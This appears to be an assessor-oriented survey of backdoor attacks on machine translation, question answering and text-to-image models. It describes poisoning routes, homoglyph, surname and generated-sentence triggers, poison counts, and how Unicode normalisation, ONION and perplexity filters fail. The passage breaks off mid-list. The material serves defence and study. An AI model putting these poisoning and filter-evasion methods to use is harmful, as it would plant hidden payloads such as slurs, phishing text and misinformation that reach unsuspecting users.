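# Backdoors in Machine Translation, Question Answering and Text-to-Image Generation

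## What a backdoor is, and why open-ended outputs change the problem

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a machine-learning model. It appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which may be a character, a word, a phrase or a meaning. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. The output the model produces when the trigger is present is called the payload. It may be a wrong label from a classifier, a planted sentence from a translation system, a false answer from a question-answering system or a different picture from an image generator.

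Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) names BadNets, by Gu and colleagues in 2017, as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu's team added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of the team's choice. The classifier learned to link the patch with that class, so it put any image with the patch into it. The altered images are the poisoned data, and their share of the training set is the poison rate. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that yield the payload, and clean performance is how well the backdoored model does on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants a high attack success rate, but also high clean performance, because people may inspect a model that gets visibly worse.

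### Adversarial examples and poisoning without a trigger

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. A backdoor is a fault in the model itself, so an input containing the trigger should have no special effect on a clean copy. Comparing the model with a clean copy is therefore a useful check, though an imperfect one. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) starts from an earlier finding that a single non-Latin character in a prompt can bias the images even when nobody has planted a backdoor, so a strange picture after a Cyrillic letter is a reason to look for a backdoor but doesn't prove that there is one.

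Some poisoning has no trigger. Availability poisoning makes a model worse on everything, so ordinary accuracy checks usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance. A backdoor lets the attacker affect more inputs, because the trigger also works on inputs written after training ended.

NIST adds that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data, which seems too strict for language systems. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies backdoors triggered by a topic, so a user who happens to ask about that topic supplies the trigger without help from the attacker.

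### The training objective

The attacker has two aims, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, write them as one quantity to minimise:

$$\min_{\mathcal{M}^*} \; \sum_{x_i \in \mathcal{D}_{tr}} \ell(\mathcal{M}^*(x_i),\, y_i) \; + \; \sum_{x_j \in \mathcal{D}^{p}} \ell(\mathcal{M}^*(x_j \oplus \tau),\, y_t)$$

$\mathcal{M}^*$ is the backdoored model. $\mathcal{D}_{tr}$ is the clean training set, in which each input $x_i$ has a correct output $y_i$. $\mathcal{D}^p$ is the poisoned set, $\tau$ is the trigger, $\oplus$ means inserting the trigger into an input, and $y_t$ is the payload. The loss $\ell$ grows as the model's output moves away from the desired output. The first sum is small when the model does well on clean data, and the second is small when triggered inputs produce the payload.

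The two sums conflict very little, because clean examples almost never contain the trigger and a model can keep both sums low by learning one extra rule. The attacker does not have to run the training, since a developer who unknowingly trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples minimises exactly this quantity.

Other authors add a weight. For text generation, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, maximise

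$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y \mid x) \; + \; (1-\lambda) \sum_{(x',y')} \log p(y' \mid x')$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to output $y$ for input $x$, and the primed pairs are the poisoned ones. A larger $\lambda$ protects clean performance. Anyone comparing papers should check which term the weight multiplies, because in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) the same letter sets the strength of the backdoor.

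The second and more important difference between the formulas is that Li and colleagues use a single payload $y_t$ for all poisoned inputs, while Sun and colleagues use a $y'$ that can vary by input. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), which gives the objective for today's large language models, also lets the payload vary.

### The baseline: a classifier that lets abuse through

Li and colleagues first tested their attack on a toxic-comment detector made of BERT, a pretrained language model, with a classification layer on top. They took all 16,225 comments with any toxic label, and an equal number of harmless ones, from a public collection of 159,571 labelled comments. They held out 3,245 of the 32,450 selected comments for testing.

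To poison the training data, the researchers replaced the first three characters of a toxic comment with homoglyphs (characters that look the same but have different codes) and relabelled the comment as non-toxic. A human reader sees the same insult, but the software that prepares text for the model does not recognise the altered word and replaces it with a marker for unknown text. The model learns to connect that marker with the label "non-toxic".

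The attack needed 87 poisoned comments, 0.3% of the training set. The backdoored detector then passed 97.91% of triggered toxic comments as harmless. On clean held-out comments, the detector's area under the curve (AUC) was 95.25% with the backdoor and 94.80% without it. AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. The gap is too small to suggest that the poison helped, but a developer who checked only the held-out comments would have found nothing wrong.

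A poison rate should be reported with the number of poisoned examples. In this experiment, 0.3% meant 87 comments, which one person could write in an afternoon. Li and colleagues also attacked a translation model with about 40.8 million training pairs, where 0.3% would be more than 122,000 pairs.

Their formula for the attack success rate is a simple count:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\big(\mathcal{M}^*(x'_i) = y_t\big)$$

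$N$ is the number of triggered inputs $x'_i$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the output equals the payload and 0 otherwise. Equality is clear when a detector has only two possible answers, but when the output is a paragraph of French or a picture of a boat, someone has to decide what counts as equal to the payload.

### How the three systems produce their outputs

The translator that Li and colleagues attacked is a sequence-to-sequence model, which takes in one string of text and produces another. Software first cuts the source sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers. The design is the Transformer of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. An encoder reworks the embeddings so that each one reflects its context. A decoder then produces the translation one token at a time. At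 every step it draws on the tokens it has already produced and, through a mechanism called cross-attention, on all positions of the encoded source. From these it computes a probability for each entry in its vocabulary, which had about 37,000 tokens in their English–German system. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

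To produce a translation of thirty tokens, the model therefore makes thirty successive choices among tens of thousands of options, while the toxic-comment detector makes one choice between two. A backdoor can control some of those choices and leave the others alone, so the output can contain a planted sentence next to a correct translation.

Large language models now do much of this work. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) placed Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 second and fourth for English–Swedish at WMT, the field's yearly translation contest. For the following year's contest, Wu, Troshin and colleagues had language models draft a pool of translations and then vote on them in pairs (*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, 2026). These models also generate text token by token, and the backdoor objective applies to them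 unchanged. However, a poison rate measured on a 2017-style translator may not carry over to them.

An extractive question-answering model has less freedom, because it must answer each question with a span of text from a given passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the best-known test of this skill, contains more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. A typical model scores every token in the passage as a possible start and a possible end of the answer, then returns the span with the best combined score. A passage of 150 tokens has 11,325 possible spans. But the model cannot return text that isn't in the passage, so an attacker who wants one fixed false answer must also get that answer into the passage.

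Text-to-image generators have more parts. Stable Diffusion, the system that Struppek and colleagues attacked, follows the latent diffusion design of Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. Stable Diffusion takes this encoder ready-made from CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, that learned together to match pictures with captions. The picture itself begins as random noise in a compressed "latent" space. A network called the denoiser estimates the noise and removes some of it, over and over, and a decoder expands the result into pixels. The denoiser learns by minimising

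$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy latent image at step $t$, $\epsilon$ is the noise that it really contains, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's estimate, and $\tau_\theta(y)$ is the encoded prompt $y$. (This $\tau_\theta$ has nothing to do with the trigger $\tau$ above.)

The prompt steers the denoiser through cross-attention, as the source sentence steers a translator:

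$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

Each location in the image supplies a query $Q$, and each text vector supplies a key $K$ and a value $V$, where $d$ is the length of a key. Each location draws most on the text vectors whose keys best match its query. The denoiser has no other access to the prompt, so anyone who controls the text encoder can change the picture without altering the denoiser's weights, as Struppek and colleagues did.

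Newer text-to-image generators are built differently. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a shift away from denoisers in which information flows only from text to image, and toward transformers that process both in one sequence. *SeFi-Image* (2026) takes its text encoder from a large language model, much as the FLUX.2 generator does. Such a system still uses a text encoder to process the prompt, but experiments on CLIP's encoder do not show how easily an attacker could backdoor newer encoders.

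### What counts as success without a label

Li and colleagues define a successful attack differently for each task. Their attack on the translator succeeds if the planted phrase appears anywhere in the output, while their attack on the question-answering model succeeds only if the whole answer exactly matches the planted one. Because the criteria differ, the headline success rates of 95.1% for translation and 91.12% for question answering do not show which system is easier to attack.

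Both tests rely on a fixed payload, but an attacker does not need one. Sun and colleagues point out that the source sentence largely determines the meaning of a translation, while a line of dialogue allows many replies with different meanings. Their poisoned translation data contains one malicious output, and their poisoned dialogue data contains 134,436, all offensive replies to particular remarks. Comparing outputs with a single target string could not score a backdoor with so many possible outputs.

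Image generators widen the attacker's choice of target again. A classifier backdoor has one kind of target, a wrong class. In *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of attacks on diffusion models, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) list five for image generators: a fixed image, a patch on the image, an added object, a replaced object and a changed style. A pixel-by-pixel comparison can confirm a fixed image. To check whether a dog has been replaced with a cat, they use an image classifier or GPT-4o. They also score how much of the rest of the prompt the image preserves, because an attack that replaces the dog but ruins the garden around it has only partly succeeded. Struppek and colleagues doubt that a single success rate can describe such behaviour, and instead measure how close the triggered output comes to what the attacker wanted.

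A sentence planted in a translation also reaches people more directly than a detector's mistake does. The reader may not know the source language and will probably take the sentence for part of the original. When a detector passes an insult as harmless, the damage depends on what other software or a moderator does next. Li and colleagues warned of translations that send users to phishing pages, and Sun and colleagues describe a shop's chatbot that abuses its customers.

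Clean performance needs its own measures as well. Four recur in the research:

| Measure | Used for | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Translation | Overlap of words and short word sequences with a human reference translation; higher is better |
| Exact match | Question answering | Share of answers identical to one of the accepted answers; higher is better |
| FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) | Images | Distance between the statistics of real and generated images, computed on features from a neural network; lower is better |
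| CLIP similarity | Images | Cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of an image and its embedding of a text; higher means a closer match |

Exact match and CLIP similarity can measure both clean performance and the payload. CLIP similarity measures clean performance when the image is compared with the user's own prompt, and the payload when it is compared with the attacker's intended prompt. BLEU is the most dated of the four metrics. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a new translation model, finds that even the later metrics xCOMET and MetricX no longer track human judgement well, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge instead. Li and colleagues and Sun and colleagues all relied on BLEU to show that translation quality stayed intact, so they may have missed losses in quality that BLEU doesn't detect.

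## Where a backdoor can enter and what can trigger it

An assessor who suspects a backdoor can begin by listing everyone who could have altered the training data, weights, code or adapters (small add-on sets of weights), and everyone who could later put a trigger into the input. The second group includes users who may unknowingly set off a backdoor by pasting in a prompt or typing a common surname.

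### How an attacker gets in

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, so the attacker in Li and colleagues' study plants poisoned text on websites and waits for developers to collect it. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model's design and controls less than 3% of the training examples. Wikipedia is an attractive target because almost anyone can edit it and many training sets include it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training set for language models. They add that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied this route less.

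An attacker can also publish a model that already contains a backdoor. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek and colleagues describe someone who downloads CLIP's text encoder, plants a backdoor in it and shares the altered copy at a web address or code repository that resembles the original. People who follow online tutorials tend to copy the download link without checking it. The attacker doesn't need the encoder's original training data or any knowledge of the victim's system. Most users run the encoder as it is, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive further training. An attacker can distribute a malicious adapter in the same way.

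Checking the data and the download will miss some backdoor attacks. Li and colleagues mention two. One, by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, changes only the code for the training loss, so that the developer's own training run plants the backdoor. The other, by Rakin and colleagues, uses hardware faults to alter a model in the memory of the victim's device. A code review might catch the first, but the second would leave the stored model file intact.

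The attacker may also be the company that runs the model. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes this case in its threat model. It assumes that users can reach the model only through the company's interface, so they cannot inspect its data, weights or code and must work from its outputs.

### How much poisoned text it takes

Earlier work on poisoning during pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, assumed an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an unrealistic amount of text for an attacker to control. Souly and colleagues instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training sets grew, to test whether more data protects a model by diluting the poison.

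They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. This gave 24 combinations, each run three times, for a total of 72 models.

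The payload was gibberish. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then by 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. A backdoored model should therefore write normally until it meets the trigger and produce nonsense afterwards. The researchers measured this by perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(w_1,\dots,w_m) = P(w_1,\dots,w_m)^{-1/m}$$

$P$ is the probability that a language model assigns to a text of $m$ tokens, so predictable text has low perplexity and gibberish has high perplexity. An attack counted as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

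The attack succeeded at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well across model sizes despite this more than twentyfold drop in the poison rate.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data with other payloads. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when the trigger followed them. The Llama result held even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

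The figure of 250 documents, however, applies to the gibberish payload, and a planted sentence or a false answer may need more or fewer. The closest comparison for translation is *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (Chen, Cheng and Huang, 2023). At the paper's lowest poison rate, 0.02%, or about 200 of a million English–Czech sentence pairs, the backdoor worked on more than 80% of triggered inputs. So a few hundred examples can also be enough to backdoor a translator, at least when the payload is a single word.

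Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the instruction and safety training that precedes release. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Their experiments show that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor during pretraining, but not that it would remain in the released model. The useful question for an assessor is still how many documents an outsider could have placed in the training data.

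### Who supplies the trigger

Wang and colleagues sort backdoors by who types the trigger. When the attacker types it, the victim is usually the company that runs the model, because the attacker can embarrass the company or make its software agents do something harmful. When users type it, they are the victims, the trigger is a common word (their example is "Trump"), and the payload is propaganda or misinformation.

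Some triggers fall in between, because the attacker writes the text and the victim submits it. Struppek and colleagues point to tools that improve a user's image prompt. A malicious tool could swap one letter for a homoglyph in the prompt it returns, and an attacker could also publish ready-made prompts that already contain the trigger. Li and colleagues warn that users may likewise copy a prepared question into a question-answering system. A trigger on a web page could also reach a translator when a reader pastes in a paragraph.

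Copied triggers are easy to lose during an investigation. If a user complains about a strange picture and the assessor retypes the prompt from a screenshot, the keyboard will enter an ordinary Latin letter instead of the trigger character, and the backdoor will not activate. The assessor needs an exact copy of the original text.

When the trigger is an ordinary word, the attacker doesn't have to deliver it, because other people already use it. Struppek and colleagues used the word "male" as one of their triggers. Chen and colleagues used the surname "Brunson" and tested it on 1,000 real tweets that contained the name. Most of the tweets set off the backdoor in models trained from scratch on the poisoned data. However, a common trigger is also more likely to turn up in routine testing, which raises the risk of discovery.

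### What a tokenizer does with a homoglyph

The Latin o has the code U+006F, the Cyrillic о has U+043E and the Greek ο has U+03BF. The model's input then depends on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens.

BERT's tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces. It replaces any word it cannot build from them with the unknown-text marker that triggered Li and colleagues' backdoor in the toxic-comment detector. Because the marker is the same for every unknown character, the model cannot tell which homoglyph the attacker used. Li and colleagues note that some misspellings produced by an older attack, TextBugger, still break into known pieces and so do not produce the marker. An assessor can check whether suspect text produces it by running the text through the system's own tokenizer and reading the tokens.

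Many newer language models and CLIP's text encoder use byte-level tokenizers, which start from the bytes in which computers store text. The Latin o takes one byte, while the Cyrillic о takes two (D0 BE in hexadecimal) and the Greek ο a different two (CE BF). The vocabulary has an entry for each of the 256 possible bytes, so no character is unknown. Instead, when a familiar word such as "boat" contains a homoglyph, the tokenizer splits it into an unusual sequence of fragments.

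The model can then tell one homoglyph from another, and an attacker can give each its own payload. Struppek and colleagues planted up to 32 backdoors in a single encoder, each with a different trigger character. With a BERT-style tokenizer, an assessor can test one unknown character in place of many others, but with a byte-level tokenizer they have to test each candidate separately.

A spell-checker will flag a word that contains a foreign letter, and Li and colleagues concede that this would stop their homoglyph attack. But they add that checking large collections of text takes time and can delete legitimate characters, such as the special letters in a mathematical formula.

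### Why Unicode normalisation is not enough

Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a code, also defines ways to merge different encodings of the same text. The Unicode Consortium recommends two of these normalisation forms, NFKC and NFKD, for loose matching because they remove "compatibility" distinctions such as font variants. Its *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2020) gives the example of ℌ, which becomes a plain H.

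Li and colleagues used letters of this kind against their translator. In their example the source sentence begins with "Unfortunately", and its first three letters come from Unicode's mathematical alphabets. Suppose that a developer runs NFKC on that sentence, and also on an image prompt in which the "o" of "boat" is Cyrillic or Greek:

| Character in the input | Code | After NFKC | Trigger removed? |
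|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bold italic U | U+1D47C | Latin U | Yes |
| Mathematical Fraktur n | U+1D52B | Latin n | Yes |
| Mathematical monospace f | U+1D68F | Latin f | Yes |
| Cyrillic о | U+043E | Cyrillic о | No |
| Greek ο | U+03BF | Greek ο | No |

After normalisation, the translator receives an ordinary "Unfortunately", but the image generator still receives the trigger. In Unicode the Cyrillic о is a letter of another alphabet, not a styled version of the Latin one, so normalisation correctly leaves it unchanged. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC would erase the meaning that some mathematical letters carry in formulas.

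Detecting the Cyrillic о requires a table of lookalike characters. The Unicode Consortium publishes one, confusables.txt, in a separate standard, *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). The table covers about 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. Software uses it to compute a "skeleton" of a text. The program normalises the text, drops ignorable characters, replaces confusable ones using the table and normalises again, according to RubyDoc.info's *Unicode::Confusable*. Two strings with the same skeleton look alike, so "bоat" contains a homoglyph if it has the same skeleton as "boat" but different character codes.

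The table is meant for detection, and paultendo warns against using it to rewrite text. It maps even the letter m to "rn", which looks similar in many fonts, so rewriting would damage normal words. The table and NFKC also disagree on 31 characters, so applying both can give different results depending on the order.

A cruder filter blocks every non-Latin character, but it also blocks people who write in other scripts, and a system that translates from Russian could not use it. Flagging only words that mix scripts avoids most of this harm but misses a trigger word written entirely in one script. An acronym made of plain Latin letters passes every filter in this section.

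Running the filter on training data can stop the model from learning a homoglyph trigger, but it does nothing about a backdoor that came with downloaded weights. Running it on user input keeps the trigger from reaching the model but leaves the backdoor in place. An assessor should therefore test the model with the filter off, because the filter would remove the triggers being tested.

### Names, shared subwords and fluent sentences

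A surname is correctly spelled and contains no strange characters, so it passes both the spell-checker and the Unicode checks. To poison a sentence pair, Chen and colleagues replaced "him" or "her" in the source sentence with "Brunson", which keeps the grammar intact.

They then tried ONION, a filter that looks for words that don't fit their sentence. It removes each word in turn and computes

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

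where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and $p_i$ is its perplexity without word $i$. A large drop suggests that the word doesn't belong. This works on a nonsense word in the middle of a sentence, but in "I want to ask Brunson to reconsider his action" the name fills a place that needs filling. Chen and colleagues report that ONION's recall, the share of triggers it caught, was between 0% and 3.9%. The totals behind these percentages change with the filter's threshold, although the number of triggers should stay the same, so the exact figures are doubtful. The failure itself is what one would expect from the formula.

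Chen and colleagues also made one backdoor respond to many words. Their tokenizer uses byte pair encoding (BPE), which keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces, so that Brunson, Watson and Jackson all end in the piece "son". When they poisoned the data with all three names, other words containing that piece also became triggers. They found 12 new triggers with 1,000 poisoned examples per name, 51 with 2,000, and 58 with 3,000. Poisoning with "Brunson" alone produced none, even with 10,000 examples. The model seems to learn to ignore the rest of the word only when it is trained on several different words that contain the piece.

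A filter that blocks the three original names would miss all the new triggers. But the published examples of new triggers are mostly strings such as "cyson" and "relaxson", which few users would type. The new triggers were also less reliable, with the average success rate falling from 90.3% with one name to 79.9% with 58 new triggers. They are more useful to an attacker who wants new triggers than to one who hopes that users will type them. When testing a suspicious name, an assessor should also try other words that share its pieces.

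Li and colleagues used sentences written by a language model as the trigger, instead of a fixed word. The language model continued the start of a real text, so each poisoned example contained a different trigger sentence. One of their generators was a small recurrent network, and the other, PPLM, steered the larger model GPT-2 toward chosen topics. In the PPLM experiments, the poisoned training sentences were about subjects such as law, religion and space, while the test sentences were about the military and monsters. The backdoor still worked, so the backdoored model had learned to recognise the generator's style rather than the subject.

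A perplexity filter is a poor defence against these triggers. When Li and colleagues measured perplexity with a GPT model, PPLM's sentences scored lower than the human-written ones, so a filter that removes improbable text would keep them. A filter that removes unusually predictable text would also discard legitimate writing, including much that people now draft with AI. The small network's sentences were easier to spot by eye, since it sometimes repeated a phrase such as "i am not sure what you are doing" within a sentence. A backdoor tied to one generator's style might also respond to text from similar generators, in which case a user could set it off by pasting in a chatbot's draft.

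### Strange images from unmodified models

In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2023) studied how homoglyphs, characters that look alike, bias the pictures from ordinary versions of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. For example, a Greek letter in a prompt for a city made DALL-E 2 draw Greek-looking buildings.

The Stable Diffusion experiment used ten prompts about people, ten about buildings and ten about other subjects such as food and clothing. Each prompt was used to generate 100 images with a foreign character between the words and 100 without. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, checked each image for features of the culture associated with the character. A Greek ο raised the share of Greek-looking buildings from 6.9% to 54.5%, and a Korean ㅇ raised the share of people with a Korean appearance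 from 0.8% to 67.7%. The Cyrillic о had the weakest effect, with no more than 10.5% of its images in any group showing the expected features.

The cause lies in the text encoder. CLIP learned mostly from English captions, and its embeddings group characters by script and place them near words for the matching culture. The researchers computed the difference between the embeddings of a Korean and a Latin character and added it to the embedding of a purely English prompt. The images changed in the same direction as when a prompt contains the Korean character. A CLIP encoder trained on about a hundred languages showed no significant association between scripts and cultures, so an assessor should expect a weaker effect in a multilingual system. Long prompts can also weaken the effect.

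The content of an odd picture can suggest whether bias or a backdoor produced it. Cultural bias usually keeps the subject and changes its appearance, so bias is an unlikely explanation if a prompt for a boat produces a portrait of one particular singer. A backdoor that only changes a style or property is much harder to tell apart from bias. Testing other letters from the same script can help, because bias should appear with many of them, while a planted trigger may be a single character. If an untouched copy of the encoder is available, a more direct test is to generate a picture with each encoder, using the same prompt and random seed, and compare the results.

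### A record for one system

An assessor can fill in the last column below before running any tests. Writing "unknown" is useful because it shows where to look first.

| Item | What to record | This system |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Sources that outsiders can edit, and how many documents one person could place there | |
| Fine-tuning data | Who wrote or labelled it, and whether the original files still exist | |
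| Weights and text encoder | Exact download address, and whether the file's checksum matches the publisher's | |
| Adapters | Author and source of each one | |
| Code | Who can change the training and loading code, and who reviews it | |
| Route of the input | Typed by users, copied from elsewhere or rewritten by a prompt tool | |
| Tokenizer | Whether it replaces unknown characters with a marker or keeps their bytes | |
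| Filters | Which checks run on training data and which on user input | |
| Clean copy | Whether an untouched version exists for comparison | |

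## Backdoors in machine translation

A translation model learns from pairs of source sentences and translations. To poison the training data, an attacker adds a trigger to a source sentence and rewrites its translation, whereas an attacker poisoning a classifier changes the label on a training example. The rewritten translation determines what users will later receive, which may be a translation with one wrong word, an extra sentence, a translation that stops halfway, or a fixed sentence in place of the translation.

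### Early attacks

Several papers from 2021 describe poisoning attacks on translation models. Wallace and colleagues made a German-to-English model translate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" and "beef burger" as "fish burger". Chen and colleagues object that the attack needs a trigger and a payload with similar meanings, which rules out most of what an attacker might want. Xu and colleagues also poisoned sentence pairs. Bicleaner, a tool for removing bad pairs from training data, could not effectively stop their carefully written English–German examples, according to *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024).

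*Putting words into the system's mouth* (2021) describes an attack that needs text in only one language. Developers often have plenty of text in the target language but few translations of it, so they machine-translate the text into the source language and train on the resulting pairs, a practice called back-translation. An attacker can exploit this by publishing English text that calls Albert Einstein a reprobate. If the machine translation into German loses the insult, the resulting pair matches a neutral German name with an insulting English one. The victim model in this study translated "Albert Einstein" from German as "reprobate Albert Einstein".

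Back-translation is still in use. *Back-Translation Still Matters* (2026) applies it to large language models for languages with few translated texts. An assessor should therefore ask where a developer got its single-language text as well as its sentence pairs.

### A planted word

Chen and colleagues replaced "him" or "her" in the source sentences with the surname "Brunson", which served as the trigger, and replaced the matching pronoun in the translations with a slur. They used a slur for East Germans in the German data and a racial slur in the Czech data. The rest of each translation stayed correct, so the model had to learn only to translate "Brunson" as the slur. A user who types a sentence containing the name gets a fluent translation with one word wrong.

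They trained some models from scratch on the poisoned data. Others started from a model that had already finished training on clean data and then trained on the poisoned data for a tenth as many steps. The English–German training set had 4.5 million pairs, and the share of triggered inputs that produced the slur was as follows:

| Poison rate | Poisoned pairs | From scratch, standard test | From scratch, tweets | Pretrained, standard test | Pretrained, tweets |
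|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | about 900 | 90.3% | 88.3% | 31.3% | 17.3% |
| 0.1% | about 4,500 | 92.5% | 93.5% | 68.3% | 45.0% |
| 0.2% | about 9,000 | 96.7% | 93.8% | 76.5% | 84.7% |

The tweets are the better test. Only 91 sentences in the standard test set had a pronoun to replace, so chance alone could move those figures by several points. The trigger in those sentences was also always a grammatical object, as it was in training. In the 1,000 real, unedited tweets, the name could be a subject, part of a full name or part of a company's name. This variety weakened the attack more on an older type of translator built on convolutional networks. At 0.02%, that translator produced the slur for 82.6% of the test sentences but only 54.7% of the tweets.

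BLEU did not fall by more than 0.15 points in any of these English–German models, so a developer who relied on it would have seen no problem.

### Does pretraining protect a translator?

At the lowest poison rate, the pretrained model looks far safer than the one trained from scratch. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because neither the trigger nor the slur appeared in the pretraining data, so the model had to learn a new word pair in few steps. The earlier coffee attack only required changing the link between familiar words.

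But the length of training may explain most of the gap. The pretrained models trained on poisoned data for a tenth as long, so at the same poison rate they processed each poisoned pair a tenth as often. It is fairer to compare the pretrained model at a 0.2% poison rate with the scratch model at 0.02%, because both then process roughly the same number of poisoned examples, counting repeats. The success rates are then close on the tweets (84.7% for the pretrained model and 88.3% for the scratch model) and for English–Czech (88.2% and 89.5%). A larger gap remains on the German standard test (76.5% and 90.3%), so pretraining may still help a little, but it is a weak reason to trust a model that was later fine-tuned on unchecked data.

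### Trying to make poisoned pairs look innocent

Chen and colleagues tried to make every poisoned pair look innocent by splitting the attack across two sets of pairs. In half of the pairs, they replaced "him" with "Brunson" in the English and left the German pronoun unchanged. In the other half, they kept "him" in the English and replaced the German pronoun with the slur. They hoped the model would connect the name with the slur through the pronoun.

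Instead, the model learned the translations in the pairs. It translated "Brunson" as a pronoun and the ordinary word "him" as the slur, which any user would soon notice. This failure does not rule out the idea, because Wallace and colleagues crafted poisoned examples that never mention the trigger phrase, so a search for the trigger would miss them. In Chen and colleagues' successful attacks, by contrast, each poisoned pair contains both the trigger and a false translation, which a data check could detect.

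An attacker can insert a backdoor by altering the tokenizer instead of poisoning training data. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) tests this on English–German translation, using tokenizer changes that substitute or insert words. The backdoor is in the tokenizer files that the victim downloads, so an assessor should compare both those files and the weights with the publisher's originals.

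### An added sentence

Li and colleagues planted a French sentence telling readers that more information about the election was available "on our website". They fine-tuned a published English–French model on the poisoned training set for one epoch, or one pass through the data.

The homoglyph attack replaced the first three letters or digits of the English sentence with lookalike characters and put the planted sentence before the correct French translation. With 0.05% of the pairs poisoned (about 20,400 of 40.8 million), the attack succeeded on nearly all of 1,000 triggered test sentences. The backdoored models' average BLEU was 0.32 points higher than the 44.03 of a model fine-tuned on clean data. This is more evidence that pretraining alone doesn't protect a translation model.

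The backdoor depended heavily on where the trigger stood. The model had seen triggers only at the front of sentences, and Li and colleagues then tested it with triggers elsewhere:

| Position of the trigger | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the sentence | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Random place | 9.1% | 20.1% | 35.6% |
| End of the sentence | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5.7% |

The exact size of these triggers is uncertain because the paper defines trigger length in characters but describes it as a number of words in this experiment. The model seems to have learned to produce the planted text when an unknown token starts a sentence, rather than wherever one appears. An assessor who adds a suspected homoglyph only to the end of a test sentence and sees a normal translation has therefore learned very little, and should also test the character at the front and in the middle.

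When the trigger was a machine-written sentence, the attack needed more poisoned data. Sentences from the small recurrent network gave success rates above 92% at a poison rate of 0.2%, about 82,000 pairs. Sentences from PPLM, the generator that steers GPT-2, gave success rates above 95% at a poison rate of just under 0.5%, about 200,000 pairs. In the published example, the model translates the sentence before the trigger correctly, then outputs the planted sentence in place of the trigger's translation, so the output has as many sentences as the input. Counting sentences could therefore reveal the homoglyph attack, which adds a sentence, but not this attack.

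Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020), in *BadNL*, tested subtler triggers on English–German translation. (The first author is a different Chen from the one who used "Brunson".) They took a pretrained model and fine-tuned it for ten epochs, with between 4,562 and 45,621 poisoned pairs in a set of about 4.56 million. The payload was a German sentence meaning "I love German", added after the correct translation. They compared four triggers:

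- An invisible character inside a word, such as a space of zero width. The text looks unchanged on the screen.
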